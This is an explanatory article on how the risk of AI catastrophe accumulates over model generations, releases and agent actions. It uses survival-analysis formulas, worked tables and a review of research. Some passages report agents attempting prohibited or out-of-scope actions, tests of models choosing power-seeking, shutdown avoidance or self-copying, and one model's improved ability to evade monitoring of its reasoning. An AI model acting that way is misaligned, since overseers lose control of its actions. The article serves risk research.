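# Cumulative risk of AI catastrophe over successive model generations and deployments

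## The argument and the arithmetic of repeated risk

The cumulative risk of AI catastrophe is the probability that AI causes an irreversible disaster over a series of models or years of operation. It can be far larger than the probability for any one model. A company that accepts a small chance of disaster with one model will probably face a similar choice with the next, and so will its competitors. Researchers model this risk with the same mathematics that statisticians use to study how long machines run before they fail.

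Here, *catastrophe* means an irreversible disaster, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI. A *generation* is a new frontier model (one at the leading edge of the field) that is more capable than the one before it. An *exposure* is one occasion on which catastrophe could happen: a training run, a release, a month of operation, or an action by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own). The arithmetic is the same whichever of these we count.

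### The premises

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), gives a compact version of the argument. It starts from what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the Faust parameter, the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continuing with AI. Aaronson put his own at 2 percent. If the head of OpenAI accepted a 2 percent risk for releasing GPT-5, the same reasoning would justify releasing GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. Aaronson's 2 percent covered AI development as a whole, so anyone who accepts 2 percent for each model has accepted a much larger total risk, perhaps without noticing.

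In numbered form the argument runs like this:

1. Each new generation of AI carries some chance of catastrophe.
2. There will be many generations.
3. Catastrophe is irreversible, so there is no further trial after it.
4. If the chance per generation never drops below some fixed level above zero, the chance of surviving them all shrinks toward zero as their number grows.
5. Long-run survival therefore requires a hazard that falls, or a *secure state*: a lasting condition in which the remaining hazard, added up over all future time, is small.

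Step 4 is mathematics. Premise 3 is close to a definition, but it is important because it rules out learning from the most serious failure. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, says that someone whose account is hacked can get a new password, whereas an existential failure allows no second chance. He compares lasting control of superintelligent AI to a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as perpetual motion, and thinks that doing well with GPT-5, 6 and 7 would not settle the matter. His position goes well beyond the argument above because he believes that the hazard cannot fall far enough, which the arithmetic does not show.

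Premise 2 is a forecast, and it could be wrong if development stalled, governments stopped it, or one very capable system settled the outcome early. Its importance depends on how far ahead one looks. An essay in Nautilus discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's view that humanity's future may be extremely long, and infers that AI has to be safe in every decade of that future, a much stricter requirement than being safe for a decade or two.

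Premise 1 rests on judgment. Häggström puts present risk levels in double-digit percentages but concedes that no reliable estimates exist for the release of a new model. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, gave a greater than 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Ten percent a decade is about 1 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly, though his remark doesn't imply that it is. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* urges readers to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise" claims of catastrophic risk, and the concrete pathways to disaster. This is a fair complaint about the inputs. Step 4 still holds, but it matters little if the risk per release is low enough. Someone who puts that risk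 at one in a million can accept a thousand releases at a total of one in a thousand. To avoid the argument's conclusion, a sceptic has to defend a figure that low for later generations as well as for today's.

### The survival formulas

Let p_i be the chance of catastrophe at exposure i, given that none has happened at any earlier exposure. The chance of getting through the first exposure is 1 − p_1. Of the possible histories that get through the first, a share 1 − p_2 also get through the second, and so on. The *survival probability*, the chance that no catastrophe has happened by exposure n, is therefore a product:

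S(n) = (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n) = Π(1 − p_i)

The probability of catastrophe by then is 1 − S(n). With the same chance at every release, the numbers come out as follows.

| Chance per release | Total risk after 10 releases | Total risk after 100 releases | Releases until the total reaches about 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 693 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 69 |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 35 |
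| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 14 |

The 2 percent row supports Häggström's "few dozen". At 1 percent per release, ten releases carry a total risk of about 10 percent, nearly the same as the sum of the individual risks. Over longer series, addition overstates the total. It gives 100 percent after 100 releases instead of 63 percent, because it counts the risk of later releases even in cases where a catastrophe has already happened. Cutting the risk per release tenfold, to 0.1 percent, lowers the total for 100 releases to about 10 percent. The developer can then make roughly ten times as many releases for the same total risk, but the total keeps rising if releases continue at that level.

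Much of the literature works in continuous time, since a system in operation can do harm on any day and not only on the day of its release. The *hazard rate*, written δ, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Over a short interval dt, survival probability S drops by δ × S × dt. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write this as dS/dt = −δS with S = 1 at the start, and the solution is

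S = e^(−H)

where H, the *cumulative hazard*, is the area under the hazard curve up to the date in question. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

The economist Li Gan (2026) calculates in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12, and therefore a risk of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a similar monthly limit, "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month", as an example of a rule a government could adopt. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would impose a risk of about 11 percent.

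Cumulative hazard, H, can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the figure Gan takes from an AI Futures Project scenario, corresponds to H = ln 4, or about 1.386. Halving H lowers the probability to 50 percent, not 37.5 percent. H is convenient because contributions from different months can be added together. The same is true of the exposures in the product formula, where an exposure with chance p adds −ln(1 − p) to H, or about 0.01005 when p is 1 percent.

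### Conditional chances, and what goes wrong without them

Successive models share training methods, staff and probably blind spots, so treating their releases as independent would be a mistake. The product formula does not assume independence, because it applies the chain rule of probability, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), once per exposure. Each p_i is the chance of catastrophe given that every earlier release passed without one, so it already accounts for any dependence between releases.

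The product formula understates the risk if someone enters unconditional probabilities instead of conditional ones. Suppose each release has a 1 percent chance of causing catastrophe, given that none has happened before. Judged from the start, the chance that catastrophe strikes at exactly release 100 is only 0.37 percent, because there is a 63 percent chance that it has already happened. Catastrophe can happen only once, so these unconditional probabilities belong to mutually exclusive events and should be added. Over 100 releases they sum to the correct 63 percent, but putting them into the product formula gives 47 percent.

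A subtler error concerns correlation. Suppose an expert gives each of the next 100 releases, considered on its own, a 1 percent chance of proving fatal if it goes ahead. These estimates constrain the total risk much less than one might expect.

| How the 100 releases hang together | Total risk | Conditional chance as safe releases pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One shared flaw: 1% chance that every release would be fatal, otherwise none | 1% | Drops to zero after the first |
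| Even odds that all are harmless or that each carries 2% | 43% | Falls from 1% to 0.24% at the last |
| No connection between releases | 63% | Stays at 1% |
| Exactly one release is fatal, and nobody knows which | 100% | Climbs from 1% to certainty |

Compounding the expert's 1 percent over 100 releases gives a 63 percent risk in every case, but this is correct in only one of them. The case of even odds is perhaps the most realistic, with the coin toss representing uncertainty about whether present safety methods work. The probability of survival in that case is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98^100, or about 0.57. Each safe release makes it more likely that the methods work, so the conditional chance of catastrophe at the next release declines, and compounding these declining chances gives the correct total risk of 43 percent. This is lower than 63 percent, but correlation between releases concentrates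 the risk in the case where the methods don't work, and there the risk over 100 releases is 87 percent.

### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an early statement of risk by repeated draws. Bostrom pictures human creativity as pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A single fatal release hidden among a hundred is a small version of the same picture. People have drawn no black ball so far, which Bostrom credits to luck and not to careful policy. His main example is nuclear fission. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo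 Szilard could not choose which of these would be true when he thought of the chain reaction in 1933.

In Bostrom's urn, a black ball ends the game, and no ball of any colour can be put back: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." Since balls stay out, the draws are not independent. In an urn of 100 balls with one black, the chance of drawing it is 1/100 at the start, then 1/99 if the first ball was harmless, then 1/98 if the second was too. The chance of surviving n draws is (100 − n)/100. Fifty draws therefore carry a risk of 50 percent, compared with 39 percent for fifty independent draws at 1 percent each. Nobody knows how many balls the real urn holds, and Bostrom's image gives no rate per draw. Engler and Fischer (2024) later set out to quantify the risk in *Drawing blanks and winning*.

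Bostrom's thesis differs somewhat from the AI argument. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", a world with weak preventive policing, weak global governance and a few actors willing to cause destruction at great cost to themselves. Institutions could therefore make a black ball survivable, which is one way to picture a secure state. He also sets the threshold for devastation below that for catastrophe, at the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. A civilization might recover from that and draw again, so premise 3 does not cover every case he considers. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

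### Repeated chances and accumulating damage

In the simplest repeated-chance model, each exposure either causes a catastrophe or leaves the world unchanged. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a different danger with a confusingly similar name in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Her *accumulative* hypothesis is that smaller AI-driven disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irrecoverable collapse. She contrasts this with the *decisive* hypothesis, which holds that catastrophe comes as one abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a misaligned superintelligence.

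Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Disinformation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have already worn down trust and institutions when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, unrest spreads, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The blackout triggers the collapse, which is unrecoverable because of the earlier damage. She separates the two pathways by where the disruption starts (many AI systems or a single one), how it spreads (through particular clusters of institutions or everywhere at once) and how it develops (by gradual interaction or by immediate acceleration).

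The survival formula can still describe Kasirzadeh's scenario if each p_i accounts for the damage done by then. Estimating p once and reusing it fails because it ignores damage that accumulates later. Suppose the chance of collapse is 0.1 percent at the first generation and lasting harm adds 0.1 percentage points at each later one. Using the first figure for all forty generations gives a total risk of about 4 percent, but the actual total is about 56 percent, even though each generation could have looked survivable when it arrived. Kasirzadeh argues for the mechanism but does not estimate how likely it is, and she leaves the evaluation of critical thresholds to other work.

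### Where the hazard comes from and how it moves

Gan distinguishes two kinds of hazard, crediting the distinction to Bostrom. *State hazard* accumulates with time spent operating systems of a given capability, because a system in use has repeated opportunities to act against its developers' intentions. *Step hazard* accumulates with each advance to a more capable system, however long the advance takes, because nobody yet knows the new system's properties. *Safety knowledge*, the stock of methods and understanding that makes present and later models less hazardous, reduces both. It carries over from one model to the next to the extent that old methods still work on new systems. Gan says nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

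The *hazard profile* is the shape of the hazard rate over time, which might have one peak or settle on a lasting plateau. The *time of perils* hypothesis posits a peak, with catastrophic risk high now but soon falling to a low level and staying there. That level need not be zero for cumulative risk to stay small over any horizon that people plan for. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural events threaten humanity with extinction at a rate below one in 870,000 a year. At that rate, the risk over a century would be about one in 8,700.

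Some models place peak risk in the *takeoff period*, the AI Futures Project's term for the time from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group estimates that this takes a year and a half at full speed. A companion paper, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), treats loss of control as absorbing, meaning that the world never recovers from it, and assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. The model therefore assumes a secure state rather than deriving one. Without that assumption, the scenario's 75 percent would cover only the risk of the first eighteen months.

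## What counts as one exposure to the risk

The yearly risk implied by a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per exposure depends on what counts as an exposure. If an exposure is the arrival of a new most capable model, which happens about seven times a year, the yearly risk is about 7 percent. If it is a month of operation, the yearly risk is 11 percent. If it is a single action by an AI agent, catastrophe would be almost certain within hours. A figure for "risk per generation" therefore means little until its author says when an exposure starts and ends and which dangers the figure includes.

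### From training runs to single actions

The earliest event that could count as one exposure is a training run. A model in training may already use tools and reach outside systems, so an accident can happen even if the company never releases that model. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reviews 22 published incidents in which agents acted, or tried to act, beyond what their operators had approved. Only one happened in deployment, and the rest happened in training, evaluations or internal tests. Developers choose which incidents to publish, so that proportion is a poor guide to where most of the danger lies, but the incidents show that exposure begins before release.

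Internal deployment, when a company's own staff use a model, comes next. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (the safety document published with the model), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls it "the first model we are deploying externally" that meets the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. By that wording, other models could have met the threshold and stayed inside the company. A count of public releases would miss any such models.

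Public releases are the easiest exposures to count because they have dates, but the count can still be ambiguous. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. This looks like one exposure to the risk that the model itself pursues harmful aims, but arguably two to the risk that a customer misuses it, since the safeguards differ.

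A month of operation is a suitable unit of exposure for dangers that build up with use. But months are not equal, because a model may answer far more queries in its sixth month than in its first, and several models usually operate at once.

Counting copies of a model partly deals with this. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days to write a prototype operating system. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 22 years of agent time. But the copies share the same weights, and so the same flaws. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 0.01 percent chance of causing a disaster. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 9.5 percent. If we don't assume independence, the chance is between 0.01 percent (all fail together) and 10 percent (no two ever fail together) by Bouke's bounds.

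The smallest unit of exposure is a single action, such as answering a query or running a command. Developers can log actions, so this is the best unit for statistics, but the chance of catastrophe per action is far too small to observe directly.

### The pace of new frontier models

The research organisation Epoch AI has data that come close to a count of generations. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, and Epoch AI records which model has the highest score at each date. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 new leaders up to June 2026, and the median leader held the top position for about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times", which is slightly imprecise because one OpenAI model sometimes replaced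 another, as when o1 passed o1-mini in December 2024.

As an illustration, if each new leader carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, given that none had happened before, the total risk over those 28 months would be 1 − 0.99^17, or about 16 percent. Applying the same 1 percent to all 168 models on the index, which were released since January 2023, gives a total of 82 percent. The second period is 14 months longer, but most of the difference comes from counting models that never led.

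The figure of 17 is uncertain. Epoch AI treats any increase in the best score as a change of leader, even when the increase is within the margin of error, and says several of the leads would be longer if only statistically significant changes counted. Scores also shift when Epoch AI refits the index to include new benchmarks; *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions seven additions in one batch. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch AI's later table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, by 161.29 to 161.00, so that change of leader no longer appears in the record.

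The lead has changed again since then. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, ranks those two models at the top of the index. Other indices have their own sequence of leaders. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

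Many releases are updates within one family, so it would be wrong to count each as an independent draw. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the update scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work. The system card reports similar results for the two models on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. An update like this probably inherits most of its predecessor's flaws, much as in the earlier case of one shared flaw, so most of the risk it adds comes from what has changed.

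Suppose a new family carries a 1 percent risk and each of five later updates adds a tenth of that. The total is 1.5 percent, whereas six independent risks of 1 percent would give 5.9 percent. The tenth is a guess and could be too low, because more capability can make an old flaw dangerous. The system card also reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

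### Converting one unit into another

The cumulative hazard, H, is used to convert risk from one unit of exposure to another. At 1 percent per new leader, 17 leaders give an H of 0.171. Dividing H by the number of months, days or queries in the same period gives the equivalent rate per month, day or query. The last row assumes a billion queries a day.

| Unit | Number in the 28 months | Chance per unit that gives a 16% total |
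| --- | --- | --- |
| New leader | 17 | 1% |
| Month | 28 | 0.61% |
| Day | about 850 | 0.02% |
| Query | about 850 billion | 1 in 5 trillion |

All four rows describe the same danger. By the same conversion, an industry-wide limit of 1 percent a month would be about 1.6 percent per new leader. The table spreads the danger evenly over time, but if most of it falls in the first days after a release, the risk is below 0.61 percent in months with few releases and above it in months with many. For large risks, dividing the probability instead of H gives the wrong rate. A 50 percent risk over a year corresponds to 5.6 percent a month, but dividing 50 by 12 gives 4.2.

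Double counting is the more serious mistake. Suppose an analyst estimates a 1 percent chance per new leader that a model will escape its developer's control while in use, and enters this for all 17. She then adds 0.61 percent for each of the 28 months because the models also run every month. Both entries cover the same escapes, so H doubles from 0.171 to 0.342 and the total rises from 16 to 29 percent, although the actual danger has not changed. She can add a monthly figure to a per-release figure only if they cover different events, such as accidents during use and accidents during training.

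### Rare behaviour at large scale

Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed language models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). If a model does something dangerous on one query in ten million, a test of 10,000 queries has a 0.1 percent chance of catching it, but the behavior will occur about 100 times in a billion queries. Even after 10,000 queries without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 300,000 failures in a billion queries.

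Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures from small tests. They start with a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth, so a query that has produced only harmless answers can still have a measurable risk. The researchers can often compute this risk from the probabilities the model assigns to words, without waiting for a bad answer.

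Most of the risk in a large deployment usually comes from the few worst queries, so the method extrapolates the top end of the distribution. Each elicitation probability p becomes a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the share of queries that score above ψ roughly follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to the worst query expected in a deployment of n queries. The method assumes that the distribution of scores has a Gumbel-type tail, for which extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a straight line. Along this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000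 has one in ten thousand, the forecast is about 0.2 percent for the worst in 10,000 and 1.7 percent for the worst in 100,000.

The researchers forecast three quantities: the elicitation probability of the worst query, the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each query once. The third is calculated with the survival formula, counting each query as one exposure. It can be high even when no single query is likely to elicit a bad answer.

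For misuse, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. They used the highest scores from 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst query in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. These forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, which gives a developer false confidence, compared with 34 percent for the method that uses only the highest scores.

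In a separate experiment on misaligned actions, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for ordinary roles such as sales or medical assistant. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no test prompt made the model choose the misaligned answer, the tail method's forecasts of how many prompts would do so in a larger set were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while the bell curve's were off by a factor of more than 10,000.

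These results support forecasting over at most three orders of magnitude, the range the experiments covered, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion spans six. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold that far but did not test it. They also assumed that users in deployment send the same kinds of queries as the testers, which is false when attackers adapt to the model. The method also requires a behaviour that testers can specify and recognise in an answer, which is easier for a chlorine gas recipe than for the first steps of an unprecedented disaster.

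### Competing hazards per attempt

A query ends with an answer, but an agent can make many attempts at a task, so Bouke takes the attempt as the unit. Bouke treats the ways a run can end as *competing hazards*, a term from survival statistics for events of which only the earliest counts. On each attempt, the agent may complete the task as authorised (with chance s), stop safely or ask a human for help (chance g), or escape its scope (chance e), meaning that it causes an effect outside what the operator allowed. Otherwise it continues until it has used its budget of K attempts. An escape is usually far from a catastrophe, though a catastrophe could begin with one.

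With constant chances and h = s + g + e, the probability of an escape within the budget is

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

With an unlimited budget, this becomes e/h, the share of all endings that are escapes. In the example below, the agent has the same 1 percent chance of escaping on every attempt.

| Situation | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task can be completed (s = 5%, g = 4%) | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
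| Task is impossible, agent sometimes stops (s = 0, g = 4%) | 8.0% | 20% | 20% |
| Task is impossible, agent never stops (s = 0, g = 0) | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |

How willing the agent is to give up makes little difference over ten attempts but a very large one over a hundred, so an escape rate measured at a single number of attempts cannot be applied to a longer run. The formula also gives the largest number of attempts that keeps the risk under a chosen limit. For the impossible task in the middle row, a limit of 5 percent allows five attempts.

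Bouke splits the escape hazard further, into e = a × b, where a is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. In a study that Bouke reanalyses, Yu, Carroll and Bentley found that one model attempted prohibited actions in 82 percent of runs and carried them out in 41 percent. The environment blocked the agent in about half of the runs where it tried. Someone who saw only the 41 percent could not tell whether the agent had held back in the other runs or had been blocked.

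Statisticians call a run *censored* if it reaches the budget without ending, because the evaluator knows that the agent had not escaped after K attempts, but not what it would have done next. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial closes. Suppose an evaluator does 100 runs of the impossible task with a budget of ten attempts each. About 8 end in escape, 32 end in a safe stop, and 60 run out of attempts. The agents make roughly 800 attempts in total, so the hazard is 8/800, or 1 percent per attempt. An evaluator who records both the 60 and the 32 as "failed" can still report an 8 percent escape rate but cannot recover the hazard, because nobody can tell how many agents were still running at each attempt.

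Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026, and 79 of them do not separate running out of budget from failure. Only 26 treat safe stopping as a separate outcome, and 23 distinguish at least partly between an out-of-scope attempt that the environment blocked and one that succeeded. Ninety do not report whether the agent knows its budget, which matters because an agent that knows it is on its last attempt may behave differently. No evaluation provides everything the model requires, so nobody can yet estimate all of these hazards from published data.

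Bouke designed both the model and the audit, so the audit questions favour what the model requires. The evaluations use 17 units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute of clock time, and rates in different units are not comparable. A second reader who reviewed a sample of 30 evaluations without seeing the original answers agreed with them on the unit only half the time.

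## Danger from operating a system and from advancing to a stronger one

Some of the danger from AI accrues with each month of operation, and some comes with each new model. If developers take twice as long over the same series of models, the monthly danger lasts twice as long, but the number of advances stays the same. Whether slowing down makes AI safer therefore depends partly on how much of the danger is of each kind.

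Bostrom drew this distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk, which builds up for as long as humanity has no defence against them. The paper's example of a step risk is the creation of the first superintelligent AI, when the risk spikes once. Afterwards, either the catastrophe has happened or a well-aligned superintelligence can prevent later ones.

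In that example, AI poses the step risk and the state risk comes from elsewhere, but Gan finds both kinds within AI. Keeping a model in service for another year adds state risk, and training its successor adds step risk, whether training takes three months or nine.

### Counting hazard by capability

Let F be capability, on a scale from 0 at the start of a period of development to 1 at its end, and let Ḟ be the pace, the capability gained per month. Operating a system of capability F carries a state hazard of h(F) per month, and advancing from it carries a step hazard of k(F) per unit of capability gained. Before any safety knowledge, the hazard rate is

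λ = h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ

Gan turns this into a sum over capability levels:

1. Adding up the hazard over time gives H = ∫ h(F) dt + ∫ k(F) Ḟ dt.
2. The pace is Ḟ = dF/dt, so a small gain dF takes dt = dF/Ḟ months.
3. Replacing dt with dF/Ḟ puts the pace under the state hazard and cancels it from the step hazard.

The result, with both integrals running from F = 0 to F = 1, is

H = ∫ h(F)/Ḟ dF + ∫ k(F) dF

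Slowing down increases the time spent per unit of capability, 1/Ḟ, which raises the state term but doesn't change the step term. Similarly, driving slowly raises the bill for a car rented by the hour but doesn't change tolls charged by the mile.

Suppose state and step hazard each contribute 0.2 at the original pace.

| Pace | State hazard | Step hazard | Total H | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
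| Half | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 45% |
| Original | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Double | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Ten times | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 20% |

A faster pace cannot bring the risk below 18 percent, because the step hazard alone contributes that much. Halving the pace raises the risk from 33 to 45 percent unless the added time yields safety knowledge. To bring the risk below 33 percent, that knowledge must cut the total hazard by more than a third, from 0.6 to below 0.4.

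The required cut depends on how much of the original hazard is state hazard. If state hazard were only an eighth of the total, halving the pace would lower the total risk if the cut exceeded a ninth. If all the hazard were state hazard, the cut would have to exceed a half. Gan assumes an even split in the takeoff scenario with a 75 percent risk. When he sets the productivity of safety research to zero in that scenario, a rule that stretches development from 18 months to 30 raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, to about 80 percent.

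The identity assumes that step hazard is proportional to the pace, so that hurrying adds no danger of its own, and that a system of a given capability is equally hazardous whenever it arrives. People could reasonably reject either assumption.

### The case for acceleration

Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the same change of variable to technology as a whole. In their simplest model, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A, which rises without limit. Cumulative hazard is then ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA, where Ȧ is the pace of technological progress, with no step term. Faster progress through any range of technology means less time spent there, so if cumulative hazard is finite, acceleration lowers it. If it is infinite, catastrophe is certain at the original pace. A temporary acceleration does not change that, but a permanent one might make the total finite. They credit Bostrom with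 making the point informally in *Superintelligence*.

Acceleration can raise cumulative risk for a long time before it lowers it. Suppose the next stage of technology carries a hazard of 0.01 a year and the stage after it carries 0.03. Each stage normally lasts 20 years, and the danger ends after the second. Doubling the pace through the first stage shortens it to ten years without changing the length of the second.

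| | Normal pace | Earlier stage at double pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk in the first 20 years | 18% | 33% |
| Risk over both stages | 55% | 50% |

After 20 years, the accelerated world has faced nearly twice as much risk as the slower one, because it reached the more dangerous stage sooner. Its total risk over both stages is still lower, because it spends only ten years at an annual risk of 0.01 and the same 20 years at 0.03 as the slower world.

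Permanently stopping progress is a poor way to limit risk in this model, because a constant hazard above zero, however small, adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly hazard might be much lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

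The benefit of acceleration can be small. In one of their simulations, the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year and rising, the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent, and leaping ten years forward raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. They also concede that if catastrophe is certain eventually, acceleration can make it happen sooner. Someone who cares about the next few decades could then have good reason to prefer a slower pace, even though it would not improve the chance of long-run survival.

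The theorem also requires a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. A company does not meet that condition if it trains stronger models faster while the rest of the world moves at its usual pace.

### Russian roulette and the danger of haste

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call step hazard *transition risk*. They model it with a hazard rate proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where the exponent ζ (zeta) sets how strongly the danger rises with the pace of advance, Ȧ. Adding up the hazard over technology instead of time means dividing by Ȧ, as before, so the hazard from each advance is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1).

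If ζ is 1, the pace of advance doesn't affect the total risk. This is the "Russian roulette" case, named after a model by the economist Charles Jones. Each new technology is like a pull of the trigger, and a given number of pulls is equally deadly whether it takes a day or a year. Stopping before the more advanced technologies does lower the risk, because it avoids some of the pulls. Gan's step term works in the same way.

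If ζ is above 1, a faster pace increases the step hazard. This could be true of AI if developers start training a new model before anyone has understood the last one. With ζ = 2, the step hazard in the earlier example is proportional to the pace. Doubling the pace lowers the state hazard to 0.1 but raises the step hazard to 0.4, while halving it gives a state hazard of 0.4 and a step hazard of 0.1. Either change raises the total from 0.4 to 0.5, and the risk from 33 to 39 percent, so the original pace is the safest.

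Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that acceleration may lower transition risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1, if society responds by spending more on safety and the same measures protect against several dangers at once. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases covers every biological experiment under way, so it costs no more when there are more experiments. They acknowledge that the argument does not apply to safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself. It probably doesn't apply to much of the testing of AI models either, since testers have to examine each new model separately.

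Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since rewritten the paper. In the abstract of the new version, dated December 2025, they conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth improves both consumption and safety. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes the new version's statement that stagnation is safe "only if the current technology state poses no such risks." This is a good reason to doubt that a permanent halt would be safe, but it doesn't show whether AI development is now faster or slower than the safest pace.

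### Whether safety follows the calendar or the technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a counterexample to their own theorem. Let the hazard rate be

δ = A × x, with x = (1 + t)^(−2)

Here x is the share of the danger that remains after safety measures, and it shrinks on a fixed schedule regardless of how fast technology advances. If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^q, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(q−2), and its integral over all t ≥ 0 is 1/(1 − q) when q is below 1 and infinite otherwise.

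With q = 0.5, cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), about 14 percent. Raising q to 0.9 brings cumulative hazard to 10 and the chance of survival to about one in 22,000. At q = 1 and above, survival is impossible. Acceleration has then eliminated the world's chance of survival, because the safety effort could not speed up to keep pace with technology.

Now suppose that safety improves with technology instead. On the path with q = 0.5, x = (1 + t)^(−2) equals x = A^(−4), so an observer could not tell from that world's history which rule applied. The rules give different results only when the pace changes.

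| What drives safety | Survival with A = (1 + t)^0.5 | Survival with A = (1 + t)^1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The calendar: x = (1 + t)^(−2) | 14% | 0% |
| Technology: x = A^(−4) | 14% | 75% |

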